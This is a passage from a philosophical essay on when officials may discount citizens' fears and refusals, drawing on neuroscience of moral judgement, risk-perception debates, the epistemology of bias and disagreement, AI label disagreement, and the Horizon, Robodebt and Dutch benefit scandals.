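The card game is therefore weak evidence for Damasio's explanation. The patients' troubles in daily life are better evidence that people can reason well about options and still choose badly, though brain damage rarely affects emotion alone. Even if Damasio is right, a computer can choose between care housing and home without bodily feelings, provided that someone has told it how much each outcome matters. His evidence is more relevant to the people who have to make that judgement, since Elliot could describe his options well but couldn't tell which ones mattered to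 him.

### Moral judgement after brain damage

Damage to the same region also seems to change people's moral judgements. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) compared six patients who had damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex with 12 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 who had no brain damage. They asked everyone about 50 imaginary scenarios. In one, enemy soldiers are about to discover a group of people in hiding, and a parent can save the group only by smothering a crying baby.

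In this research, a *utilitarian* judgement favours whatever leads to the most welfare overall, such as smothering the baby. A *deontological* judgement treats some acts as wrong even if they would lead to more welfare. The six patients were more likely than either comparison group to approve of doing serious personal harm to save more people. Their answers were normal when the harm was less direct. Like everyone else, they also rejected personal harm that served only someone's convenience, so they had not lost all sense of right and wrong.

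The philosophers Kahane and Shackel objected in *Do Abnormal Responses Show Utilitarian Bias?* that many of the scenarios didn't set good consequences against a duty, so approval in them wasn't really utilitarian. The original team then reanalysed its data using different definitions of "utilitarian" and got the same result each time.

Other findings make it hard to describe these patients as simply lacking emotion. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. A utilitarian would accept a small share because it is better than nothing, but *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that the same patients were more likely than others to reject unfair offers, as if they were angrier. Moll and de Oliveira-Souza (2007), in *Response to Greene*, suggest that the damage affects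 some moral feelings and spares others, perhaps weakening compassion but not indignation.

The patients were also answering questions about imaginary cases, so their answers on trolleys and babies don't show what they would do in a real emergency. Players of the ultimatum game, by contrast, made real choices about money.

McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, rejected harming one person to save others more often than healthy people did. Skin measurements also showed more emotional arousal in the patients. This supports the view that emotion affects such judgements, but it doesn't show whether emotion makes them better or worse.

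The results reported by Koenigs and colleagues fit two opposing descriptions. A utilitarian may say that the brain damage freed six people from a prejudice against doing the right thing. Someone who thinks it wrong to smother the baby may say that the patients could no longer recognise a reason that other people do. Nobody can choose between these descriptions without first deciding what is right in these cases, and this is the most important limit on what the study can show.

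The patients' judgement looks clearly worse in one kind of case, when someone tries to harm another person and fails. In a 2010 study, patients with ventromedial damage judged attempted harms, including attempted murder, as more permissible than other people did. A review of such research, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, concludes that these patients judge actions mostly by outcomes and neglect intentions. If someone puts what he thinks is poison in a colleague's coffee and it turns out to be sugar, most people think he did something terribly wrong. Even most utilitarians would want to know about his intention, since he may try again.

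### The argument that emotional intuitions deserve less weight

The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer think that research on the brain can help decide between such judgements. Their main example is a pair of imaginary cases. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a switch that diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. Most people approve of pulling the switch but not of pushing the man. The argument against trusting their reaction to the footbridge goes roughly like this:

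1. The intuition that it is wrong to push the man comes from an automatic emotional response.
2. That response depends on whether someone does harm up close, with the force of their own muscles.
3. Whether the harm is done in that way is morally irrelevant.
4. An intuition that depends on a morally irrelevant feature is poor evidence of what is right.
5. So people should discount the intuition.

In 2001, Greene and colleagues supported premise 1 by scanning people's brains and finding that areas associated with emotion were more active when they considered personal dilemmas like the footbridge. The patients in Koenigs's study provide some further support. For premise 2, Greene and colleagues reported in 2009 that 31% of people approved of pushing the man by hand, but 63% approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a distant switch. Singer suggests that people evolved a strong aversion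 to hitting and pushing because, for most of human history, they could harm one another only at close range, and that they had no chance to evolve an aversion to using switches.

In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), the philosopher Selim Berker accepts the science for the sake of argument but objects that premise 3 is a moral judgement. No brain scan shows that the use of muscles is irrelevant to right and wrong, so Greene and Singer have to rely on their own moral intuition for that. Once they have premise 3, premise 1 adds nothing. A verdict reached by calm calculation would be just as suspect if it depended on a morally irrelevant feature, so it doesn't matter whether the person was emotional.

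Greene replied in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014) that science can still help support important moral conclusions when combined with a moral premise that hardly anyone disputes. If researchers find that juries' verdicts depend on a defendant's race, people should distrust those verdicts. The conclusion requires both the moral premise that race is irrelevant to guilt and the research, because jurors may not know that race affects them. Greene thinks the footbridge case is similar. People don't usually believe that it matters morally whether they kill with their hands or with a switch, and they may be surprised to learn that the difference affects their answers.

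I find nothing wrong with this as a reply to someone who agrees with premise 3.

However, the 2009 experiments also showed that muscular force affected people's answers only when the harm was a means of saving the five. Many deontologists think it matters a great deal whether someone uses another person as a means. By their standards, the emotional response to the footbridge case depends on both a morally relevant factor and an irrelevant one, which is a reason to refine the intuition rather than discard it.

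In his second argument, Greene compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Emotional responses are like the automatic settings, and work well in situations that evolution, culture or personal experience has shaped them for. He argues that it would take a miracle for them to work equally well on problems nobody has faced before, so people should rely more on deliberate reasoning, the manual mode, for those problems. This argument doesn't depend on calling any particular feature of a situation irrelevant.

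Neither argument helps the city much. An official who discounts the resident's dread as a response to something irrelevant has to assume that living among her own things doesn't matter, which is what she disputes. And losing a home is a very old human problem, so Greene's camera analogy gives no special reason to distrust her feelings about it. His argument has more force against fears of new technologies.

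### The dispute over public fears

In his essay *The Laws of Fear* (2001), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people make many mistakes in thinking about risk. They judge a danger to be common if they can easily recall an example. When a possible outcome frightens them, they attend to how bad it would be and forget how unlikely it is, which Sunstein calls *probability neglect*. In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, he proposed giving more power over risk to expert agencies that are insulated from politics and use cost–benefit analysis. Where the public fears a very unlikely danger, he thought officials might do best to change the subject, because even reassuring discussion can increase alarm.

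In *Fear of Democracy*, a critical review of the book, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) argued that many fears Sunstein considers irrational express people's cultural values. Experts who ignore those fears therefore keep factual mistakes out of the law but also detach it from citizens' ideas of a good society.

In his later article on emotion, Kahan distinguishes three models of how people judge risks:

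- **The rational weigher** adds up the expected costs and benefits of an activity. Her emotions are a by-product: she feels afraid because she has concluded that the risk is high.
- **The irrational weigher** lacks the time, information or ability to do that, so she uses her feelings as a shortcut. They often mislead her. This is Sunstein's model.
- **The cultural evaluator** asks what it would mean for society to accept or restrict an activity. Her emotions help her see which position fits her values.

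The evidence counts against the rational weigher model. Experiments show that people's feelings about an activity shape their beliefs about its risks, but under this model the beliefs should shape the feelings. Kahan admits, though, that most of the evidence fits both of the other models. For example, news of a school shooting makes some Americans more worried about guns, as Sunstein would expect because the event is vivid. The same news makes others more worried about gun control, because the law prevented the teachers from carrying guns. Vividness alone doesn't explain why the two groups draw opposite conclusions.

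Kahan also cites a survey in which 87% of people who opposed more gun control agreed it would be wrong to disarm law-abiding citizens even if doing so greatly reduced crime. For these people, a better estimate of how many lives gun control saves wouldn't settle the question.

Kahan, Slovic and others tested the two remaining models against each other by asking people about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials. About 80% had heard little or nothing about it, yet almost 90% had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Feelings explained more of the differences in opinion among people who already knew something about nanotechnology, and among those the researchers had just informed about it. If feelings were a substitute for information, they should have explained less of the differences in these groups.

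Kahan says the study is "definitely not" conclusive. It counts against the idea that people use feelings only to fill gaps in their knowledge. But it doesn't show that the better-informed people were using their feelings well, since people can also use new information to defend a first impression.

Kahan calls the influence of people's worldviews on their factual beliefs *cultural cognition*. In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replied that cultural cognition is a product of *bounded rationality*, the limits on people's time and ability to think. For instance, people often believe what those around them believe because they can't check everything themselves. Sunstein agreed that officials in a democracy must not neglect people's values, but held that they may ignore people's errors of fact.

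Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that a genuine commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing public views of risk as products of bounded rationality. They denied that biases and mental shortcuts can explain cultural cognition. But they said the law should respect beliefs that come from cultural cognition only "sometimes", and conceded that democracy doesn't require respect for every culturally grounded belief, however wrong.

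Kahan returned to the dispute ten years later in *Is cultural cognition an instance of “bounded rationality”?*. By then he and his colleagues had repeatedly found that people who scored highest on tests of careful reasoning disagreed most along cultural lines about risks such as climate change and fracking. In one experiment, people good with numbers interpreted a difficult table of data much better when it supported their side on gun control than when it didn't. Later attempts to repeat that experiment have had mixed results. If the pattern is real, a lack of careful thought doesn't explain these disagreements, which counts against Sunstein's diagnosis.

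But it doesn't count against his distinction between values and errors. A false belief about how many people a technology kills is an error whether it comes from haste or from loyalty to friends. Kahan himself argued in 2016 that it can be rational for an individual to believe what her group believes, since her opinion won't change the climate but disagreeing may end her friendships. He added that when everyone does this, society is slow to agree on the best evidence about real dangers. So a fear can express a person's values and still rest on a mistake that could get people killed.

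Kahan cites data suggesting that feelings and politics affect scientists' judgements of risk much as they affect the public's. Still, scientists usually know more about how often reactors fail, and a cultural attachment doesn't make a layperson's estimate more accurate.

Kahan also offered what may be the best defence of Sunstein's proposal. In a blog post, *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), he suggested that talk of costs and benefits helps people avoid fighting over whose way of life the law endorses. An official who limits a pollutant because it causes 40 deaths a year doesn't have to declare that environmentalists are better people than factory owners. This political reason for using the language of cost–benefit analysis doesn't depend on the claim that fears are errors.

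Huang argues in *Diverse Conceptions of Emotions in Risk Regulation* that no single model fits every emotion, person and situation. Some fears are biases, others are perceptions of value, and the same person may have both kinds. This seems right, and it means an authority has to examine each fear separately, or even the parts of a single fear.

### Taking apart a fear of nuclear power

Suppose that a woman called Marta opposes a nuclear power station near her town because it frightens her. Her fear might have several parts, each of which raises both a factual question and a question about values:

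| What Marta fears | What evidence can help establish | What depends on values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An accident will kill people in the town | How likely an accident is, and how many it would kill | Whether one disaster that kills 100 people is worse than 100 separate deaths |
| The waste will endanger later generations | How long it stays dangerous, and how well storage works | Whether it is wrong to leave them a problem they never agreed to |
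| The company will impose the risk on the town | Who gets the electricity and the profits, and whether the town had a say | Whether a small risk requires the consent of those who bear it |

The factual part may well be mistaken. Hannah Ritchie of the research publication Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power causes about 0.03, including those from the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Wind power causes about 0.04. A large reactor produces roughly 8 terawatt-hours a year, so the expected deaths each year from producing that much electricity are:

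- Coal: 8 × 25 = 200
- Wind: 8 × 0.04 = 0.32
- Nuclear: 8 × 0.03 = 0.24

If the alternative to the reactor is a coal plant, and Marta opposes the reactor because she thinks it would kill more people, she is almost certainly wrong. The estimate of deaths from nuclear power is uncertain, because major accidents are rare and experts disagree about how many people Chernobyl killed. But the estimate would have to be more than 800 times too low for nuclear power to be as deadly as coal.

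Marta could accept these figures and still judge a death from radiation to be worse than one from air pollution, because radiation also frightens survivors and can empty a whole town. That value judgement could be reasonable. But to prefer coal on this ground alone, she would have to consider a death from radiation more than 800 times as bad as one from air pollution. Few people would accept that once they saw it stated, so the calculation gives her reason to reconsider her values as well as her beliefs.

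If the alternative is wind power, the expected deaths are almost the same, and the other parts of her fear can decide the matter. Kahan observes that some people are troubled by what leaving ever more toxic waste to future generations would say about a society's values. An estimate of how likely those generations are to find a solution doesn't address that concern. Marta can share it without making a factual mistake. A cost–benefit analyst could ask how much she would pay to avoid the waste, but she might answer that the company has no right to create it at any price, which he can't record as a sum of money.

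The official could find out which part matters most to Marta by asking whether she would welcome the reactor if she believed it was safer than coal. If she would, her objection is mainly factual, and better information may remove it. If she would still oppose it, the official should ask her why. Her answer might be about consent or future generations, but she might also dislike big companies and oppose anything they built.

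An emotion can therefore express a value that deserves no weight. Kahan's example is a patient who is terrified of catching HIV from an infected surgeon but calmly accepts many larger risks from the same operation. He suggests that the fear may express condemnation of the groups people associate with AIDS. An official who discovered this would have good reason to discount the fear, but that reason would be moral, since the size of the risk doesn't show that the condemnation is wrong.

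The city can question its residents in the same way. If a woman dreads being alone in care housing, figures on visits may reassure her. But if she dreads waking up every morning in a room that isn't hers, the city has no figure that would show she is mistaken.

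## When disagreement is a sign of bias

An official with no figure showing that the woman is mistaken may still call her biased. He might say that people cling to what they have, and that she has had her house for forty years. If he is right, the city can discount her refusal without finding an error in it, and it can explain the other 699 refusals the same way. Step 4 of the argument needs an explanation like this because it treats every refusal as an error.

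### The standard behind a charge of bias

In *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly argues that a bias is a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A coin is biased if it tends to land heads more often than a fair coin would. A referee is biased if his calls favour one team, because the rules require him to treat both alike. If his mistakes are random and help each team equally often, he is incompetent but not biased.

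This definition may be too broad. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias*, a critical review of the book, describes a basketball referee who misapplies one rule, always blaming the attacker for a certain kind of collision that is the defender's fault. His errors are systematic, but he makes them equally often against both teams, so he seems mistaken rather than biased. Kelly considers similar cases, such as a person who always makes the same slip in long division, and replies that he is refining the ordinary concept, not reporting exactly how people use the word. The reviewer thinks that departing from a standard isn't enough for bias, but the dispute hardly matters for the city, because nobody in this debate thinks that a judgement can be biased without departing from some standard.

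To call the woman biased, the official has to say which standard she departs from. If he thinks she cares too much about her home, he has to establish how much a home should matter compared with a year and a half of life, and he hasn't done so. If his only evidence is that she refuses to move, he is just repeating that he disagrees with her.

Calling a preference "status quo bias" doesn't supply the standard needed to show that it is mistaken. Preferring what one already has is a bias only if already having it is irrelevant to the choice. Few people would call a man biased for refusing to leave his wife for a stranger who scored slightly higher on a compatibility test.

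The official could appeal to the woman's own standards. Suppose she says that a year and a half of life means nothing to her, but she puts up with a painful treatment that is likely to give her six more months. He can point out the tension without assuming that the move is good for her. She may then change her mind, or explain that the treatment, unlike the move, doesn't require her to give up the house.

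Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, describes a tempting shortcut, which he calls the Dogmatic Dismissal Strategy. It goes roughly like this:

1. Our view is correct.
2. So the person who disagrees with us is mistaken.
3. She has the same evidence and is just as intelligent, and she hasn't merely slipped up.
4. So she is probably biased.

Anyone could use this argument against anyone, including people who know far more than they do. The 700 residents, for example, could use it against the city.

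### The bias blind spot

People are also poor judges of who is biased. Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot*, found that people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. After the researchers explained to some participants how people come to overrate themselves, 63% of those who had rated themselves better than average still insisted that their ratings were accurate, according to the *bias blind spot* entry in The Skeptic's Dictionary. Warren (2019), in *The “bias blind spot” just replicated*, reports that other researchers have since reproduced the basic finding.

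In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) measured how strongly individuals tend to see themselves as less biased than others. Participants read descriptions of 14 biases and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they and the average American showed each one. Only one of 661 adults claimed to be more biased than average. People who thought themselves unusually unbiased did not make better decisions overall.

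In one of the experiments, participants estimated the weight of 30 household objects from photographs, saw another person's guess, and could then revise their own. The researchers calculated how much use each person made of the advice:

Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 10 kg, sees a guess of 20 kg and settles on 12 kg gives the advice a weight of 0.2. The average weight was about 0.22 for people with a small blind spot and 0.16 for people with a large one. In another experiment, a short text about a common error in judging other people's behaviour helped readers with a large blind spot less than it helped others. The effects were modest, the participants were paid online volunteers, and part of the blind spot may come from how people interpret the survey questions. The results still suggest that people who are surest of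 their own impartiality learn somewhat less from others.

Ballantyne explains the blind spot partly by the evidence people use. They judge others by behaviour but look for bias in themselves by introspection, which rarely reveals it. An analyst who remembers trying hard to be fair will probably conclude that she was. Ballantyne compares her to a pilot at high altitude, who may be short of oxygen and still feel clear-headed. The pilot needs an oxygen detector, and the city's nearest equivalent might be to have outsiders compare its past forecasts with what happened to the people it moved.

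The residents have blind spots too, so this research doesn't show that they are right. But it does undermine an official's argument that they must be wrong because he has been impartial. The essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* also warns that learning about biases can make matters worse by giving people more ways to dismiss any argument they dislike.

### Judging an opponent independently of the dispute

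Philosophers who study disagreement have proposed a rule against begging the question in this way, which Christensen calls Independence in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*. Under this rule, a person deciding how far to trust someone who disagrees with her should not rely on the reasoning that led to her own view of the disputed question.

In his main example, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One works out that they owe $43 each, and the other gets $45. In past disagreements, a calculator has shown each of them to be right equally often. The first friend can't reasonably think, "The answer is $43, so she must have made the mistake." The first friend should become much less sure of her own answer.

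Christensen (2014), in *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, contrasts this with a school music contest. A listener is convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel, but the man in the next seat, who turns out to be Aksel's father, thinks the opposite. The listener can discount his opinion because parents tend to overrate their children, and she can know this without relying on her own opinion of the two performances.

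The city can follow the same rule. It may discount a resident's refusal to move because she misread the forecast, or because she is repeating the advice of a nephew who lives in her house rent-free, but not because it thinks the move would be good for her, since that is the question in dispute.

One objection is that Independence makes it too hard to dismiss cranks. Kelly's example is a Holocaust denier. A historian would dismiss him because he doesn't know the relevant facts, but those facts are her reasons for believing that the Holocaust happened. If she has to set them aside, she may seem to have no grounds for trusting her own judgement over his.

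Bogardus and Brinkerhoff (2015) suggest a reply in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, their review of the book in which Kelly gave this example. Before meeting any denier, the historian could adopt a general policy of not giving way to people who have only part of her evidence. That works for an ignorant denier but not for one who has read everything she has.

Christensen's more general answer is that a person should lose confidence only if she has strong, independent reasons to think that those who disagree with her are well informed and reason well. He applies this to Americans who reject evolution and who hold that scripture overrules science wherever the two conflict. He shares so little common ground with them that he has no independent reason to consider them reliable about human origins, so their disagreement need not lower his confidence.

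Christensen's version therefore doesn't require anyone to move halfway toward a crank's view. Independence remains controversial, though, and *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents further counterexamples before endorsing a revised version. A weaker principle is enough here, namely that the disputed verdict can't be the only evidence that the other side is biased.

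The 700 residents accept the forecast, unlike the people who reject science, though a defender of the city might compare the two groups because the residents won't weigh their homes against years of life. The residents also know a great deal about what living at home is like for them, and the city can recognise this without first deciding whether they should move. So the city has good independent reasons to take their refusals seriously, at least about how much home matters to them.

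A reason for discounting an opponent's view can mislead even when it is independent of the disputed question. Christensen imagines a supporter of the minimum wage who discounts conservative economists because economists are well off, and an opponent who discounts liberal economists because universities prefer to hire liberals. Neither argument assumes anything about the effects of a minimum wage. But each conveniently protects an existing belief, so both people will probably overrate their argument. Christensen concludes that people should often judge their opponents more generously than they are inclined to.

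### What an authority can learn from an objection

Probability theory limits what an authority may conclude from dissent. Suppose that it is 70% confident that a policy is good, and it thinks that dissent has a probability of 0.2 if the policy is good and 0.8 if it is bad. When people object, Bayes' theorem gives its new confidence:

P(good, given dissent) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37

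The authority should now think that the policy is probably bad. It would have reached a different answer if it had expected people to react differently:

| Probability of dissent if the policy is good | Probability of dissent if it is bad | Confidence after dissent | Confidence after silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

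In the second row, the authority thinks that people are equally likely to object either way, so it learns nothing from whether they object, and its confidence stays at 0.7. An official who holds that feelings are just noise is in effect making the same assumption.

In the last row, the authority treats dissent as a sign that it is right. This isn't always absurd. If a city introduces a new check on bribery, complaints from contractors who used to win every tender may be a good sign. But then silence must be a bad sign, and confidence falls to 0.65 if nobody complains. On average, weighted by how likely each outcome is, the authority's confidence has to stay where it started:

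0.57 × 0.74 + 0.43 × 0.65 ≈ 0.70

An authority is inconsistent if it takes protest as proof that it has upset the prejudiced but would also have taken silence as proof of consent. It may give dissent little weight, or even count it in a policy's favour, but in the second case it must count silence against the policy. It also needs evidence for how likely it thinks people are to object to good policies and to bad ones. If a city believes that its residents object to everything, it could check how often they objected to past projects that went well and to ones that went badly, using a measure of "went well" that doesn't assume the city was right.

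The number of objections matters too, but only if people reach them independently. With the probabilities in the first row, a second independent objection would lower the authority's confidence from 0.37 to about 0.13. If all 700 residents had refused because of the same false rumour, their refusals would count for little more than a single refusal. The city can find out whether this happened by asking residents for their reasons. If a resident says that the new building has no handrails, the city can check that, whatever her motives.

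Railton's theory implies that what is good for a resident depends partly on what she would want once she understood her options. If that is right, the city also can't assume that informed people are just as likely to refuse a move that is good for them.

### When a diagnosis of bias is sound

The simplest ground for suspecting bias is a pattern of factual errors that somebody can check. A single error isn't enough, since people also make random mistakes. Suppose the city asks residents to estimate ten risks, and nearly everyone overestimates the risks of moving and underestimates the risks of staying. Their errors would consistently favor staying, and the city could show this by comparing their estimates with figures that don't depend on whether anyone ought to move.

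A conflict of interest can also justify suspicion. If a contractor earns a fee for each resident it moves, the city should be wary of the contractor's reports that people settle in happily. Ballantyne adds that one should check for anything that might counteract the bias. For example, Aksel's father might be a professional contest judge trained to avoid favouritism. A resident's wish to keep her home differs from the contractor's interest in the fee because what she cares about is part of what is good for her.

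People may also show bias by failing to change their minds when they should. Ballantyne discusses the Flat Earth Society, whose members include clever people who know about the photographs taken from space. They have the same overwhelming evidence as everyone else, so something must have gone wrong in how they respond to it. Few policy disputes involve evidence that strong. When the evidence is weaker, it helps if people say in advance what would change their minds. A resident might say she would move if her sister could visit every week, then raise a new objection on learning that her sister can. An official may reasonably wonder whether she is responding to evidence, though perhaps her sister was never her main reason. The city should also say in advance what results would make it stop moving people.

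Correctly diagnosing a resident's bias about something gives the city a reason to rely less on what she says about it, but not a reason to believe the opposite. Aksel may have played better after all. And a resident who exaggerates the risk of falls in care housing may still be an excellent judge of how much she would miss her garden.

### How the charge has been abused

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes *testimonial injustice*, which happens when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of a prejudice about people like her. Fricker takes one example from the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has killed her fiancé. The fiancé's father tells her that there is female intuition and then there are facts, even though she has found the rings that her fiancé promised never to take off.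 The father's prejudice leads him to treat her evidence as a feeling.

An official could make the same mistake with an 84-year-old who sounds frightened. If she says the night staff ignore the call bells, he may write down that she is anxious about moving. Her complaint is a factual claim he could test by pressing a bell.

Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed many political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", a supposed illness that could develop slowly in people who seemed normal to everyone else. Its symptoms could include "delusions of reform". General Pyotr Grigorenko, who campaigned for the rights of the Crimean Tatars, received a related diagnosis. After the police arrested him in 1969, psychiatrists in Tashkent found him sane. A second panel, at the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, declared him mentally ill, citing his reformist ideas, and the state confined him until 1974. American psychiatrists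 who examined him a few years later found no mental illness.

A city that calls its residents biased can make the same error in reasoning as the Moscow panel that diagnosed Grigorenko, though calling people biased is not comparable to locking them up. The panel treated his disagreement with the state as a symptom, so he could hardly argue against the diagnosis without seeming to confirm it. The panel needed evidence of illness that was independent of his politics, such as confused thinking about everyday matters.

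### Disagreement in training data

Developers of AI systems have to decide what to do when the people who label their training data disagree. Suppose ten people judge whether a joke is insulting, and six say yes. Under majority labelling, the developer records the joke as insulting and discards the split. The other four answers then count as errors, as does the same answer from a model.

Treating disagreement with the majority as a sign of bias is reasonable if a question has a correct answer that most labellers are likely to find, such as how many dogs are in a photograph. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that expert labellers may be outnumbered on harder questions. If a question has several defensible answers, a vote can show which is the most popular but not that the others are mistakes.

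For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. For each dialect, two men and one woman, all native speakers, judged whether the comments were sexist towards women. If the woman found a comment sexist and neither man did, her judgement would count as an error under a majority label.

Bazaid and Zubiaga kept the labellers' individual judgements and found that AI models made more "errors" on comments the labellers disagreed about. They also found that models with fairly similar overall scores failed in opposite ways. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, wrongly flagged material such as religious advice on modesty, while smaller models trained for the task missed subtler sexism.

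One alternative to a majority label is a *soft label*, which records how the labellers split. The joke would get a label of 60% insulting, and the developer would train the model to predict that figure. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's study, soft labels brought the smaller models closer to the labellers on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. The models still couldn't reliably tell which comments were contested.

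*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) reports a clearer gain in finding arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. With soft labels, the model found 71% of the less obvious cases, up from 61%. The researchers also changed the training method, so the labels may not explain the whole improvement.

Something similar can happen when developers train a chatbot on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a model that scores each answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that a person will prefer it to another answer. When there are only two answers, the one most people prefer ranks first.

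Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are American government grants for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80% of users are well off and lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grants, while the other 20% gain 20 units. The average effect of including the information is:

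0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2

Including it does far more good than harm, but 80% of the comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. More comparisons of the same kind won't help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited data about which of two answers people prefer can't always reveal which answer is better on average, because the data leave out how much each person has at stake. The city would have the same problem if it counted only how many residents wanted to move.

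Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the model to predict a range of scores for each answer rather than a single score. Developers can take a wide range as a sign that people disagree or that they judged by different criteria. In one test, half of the training data rewarded helpful answers and half rewarded harmless ones. With standard training, the model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts that other researchers had designed to trick chatbots. Using the new method and penalising answers with a wide range of scores reduced that to 13%, with only a slight loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness.

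A developer who finds a disagreement still has to decide what to do about it. Giving more weight to people with a lot at stake would help the poorer students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### People who had to prove a computer wrong

Three scandals show what can happen when an authority assumes its records are right and leaves anyone who disagrees to prove otherwise. Unlike the dispute over the residents' homes, these cases mostly concerned facts that somebody could have checked.

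Horizon, which Britain's Post Office introduced from 1999, was ordinary accounting software, but faults in it sometimes made money appear to be missing from a branch when none was. The Post Office required the subpostmasters who ran the branches to make up the shortfalls, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Jo Hamilton, a subpostmaster, rang the helpline about a shortfall of about £2,000, and it doubled when she followed the instructions. Many others recalled helpline staff telling them that nobody else was having problems.

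The first volume of the report from Sir Wyn Williams's public inquiry, published in July 2025, found that courts had convicted about 1,000 people during the years the Post Office used Horizon data, and that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. It also found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon system could produce false shortfalls.

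The Court of Appeal explained in 2021 how the Post Office had reversed the burden of proof. Its prosecutors treated a shortfall on the screen as a real loss and left the accused to show that no money had gone missing. Subpostmasters could hardly do that without technical records that the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, controlled. Their defence was harder still because, from 2000, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't.

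Each complaint was also evidence about Horizon. Hundreds of similar reports from people who had never met are much more likely if the software is faulty than if it works. But the Post Office treated many of them as excuses from dishonest people, so the complaints did little to reduce its confidence in the software. In a 2019 judgment, Mr Justice Fraser compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat.

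Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the government took people's annual income from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year, and compared the result with the income they had reported while receiving benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden A$13,000 over the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing. To clear herself, she might have to find payslips from years earlier.

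According to a 2021 Federal Court judgment, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people in this way. In 2023, the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government had been warned in 2017, when Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an averaged income did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept averaging incomes until late 2019.

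The Dutch childcare benefit scandal involved a more sophisticated system, in which the tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to select applications for closer checks. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had unlawfully used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an indicator of risk. But the algorithm was only part of the scandal. Officials also targeted whole groups of parents on their own initiative because they suspected particular childcare agencies of fraud.

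A harsh reading of the law then made small errors ruinous. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove she had paid the last €200 of her own contribution might have to repay all of it. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, a month after a parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*.

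Earlier inquiries had examined a group of parents who used one childcare agency. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families whose benefits the tax authority had stopped while it waited for them to prove they were entitled to the money. Two years later, an official committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner concluded that the authority had treated these parents with "institutional bias". The committee held that officials should examine each person's case before deciding that she is guilty, a standard that applies whether or not any particular parent had committed fraud.

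## Overriding people for their own good

The authorities were wrong about many subpostmasters and Robodebt claimants. Suppose instead that the city is right about one of the 700 residents, Edith, who is 84. She would be better off in care housing, even counting what her home means to her and how much she would hate a forced move. She understands the forecast and still refuses. Moving her would be *paternalism*, interfering with a person against their will for their own good. To justify it, the city needs a reason why being right entitles it to act.

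### Mill's two arguments

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to other people, which is known as the *harm principle*. He wrote that a person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Under this principle, the city could act if Edith kept leaving the gas on in a block of flats, because an explosion would hurt her neighbours. It could not force her to move so that she lives longer, though officials could advise her and even plead with her.

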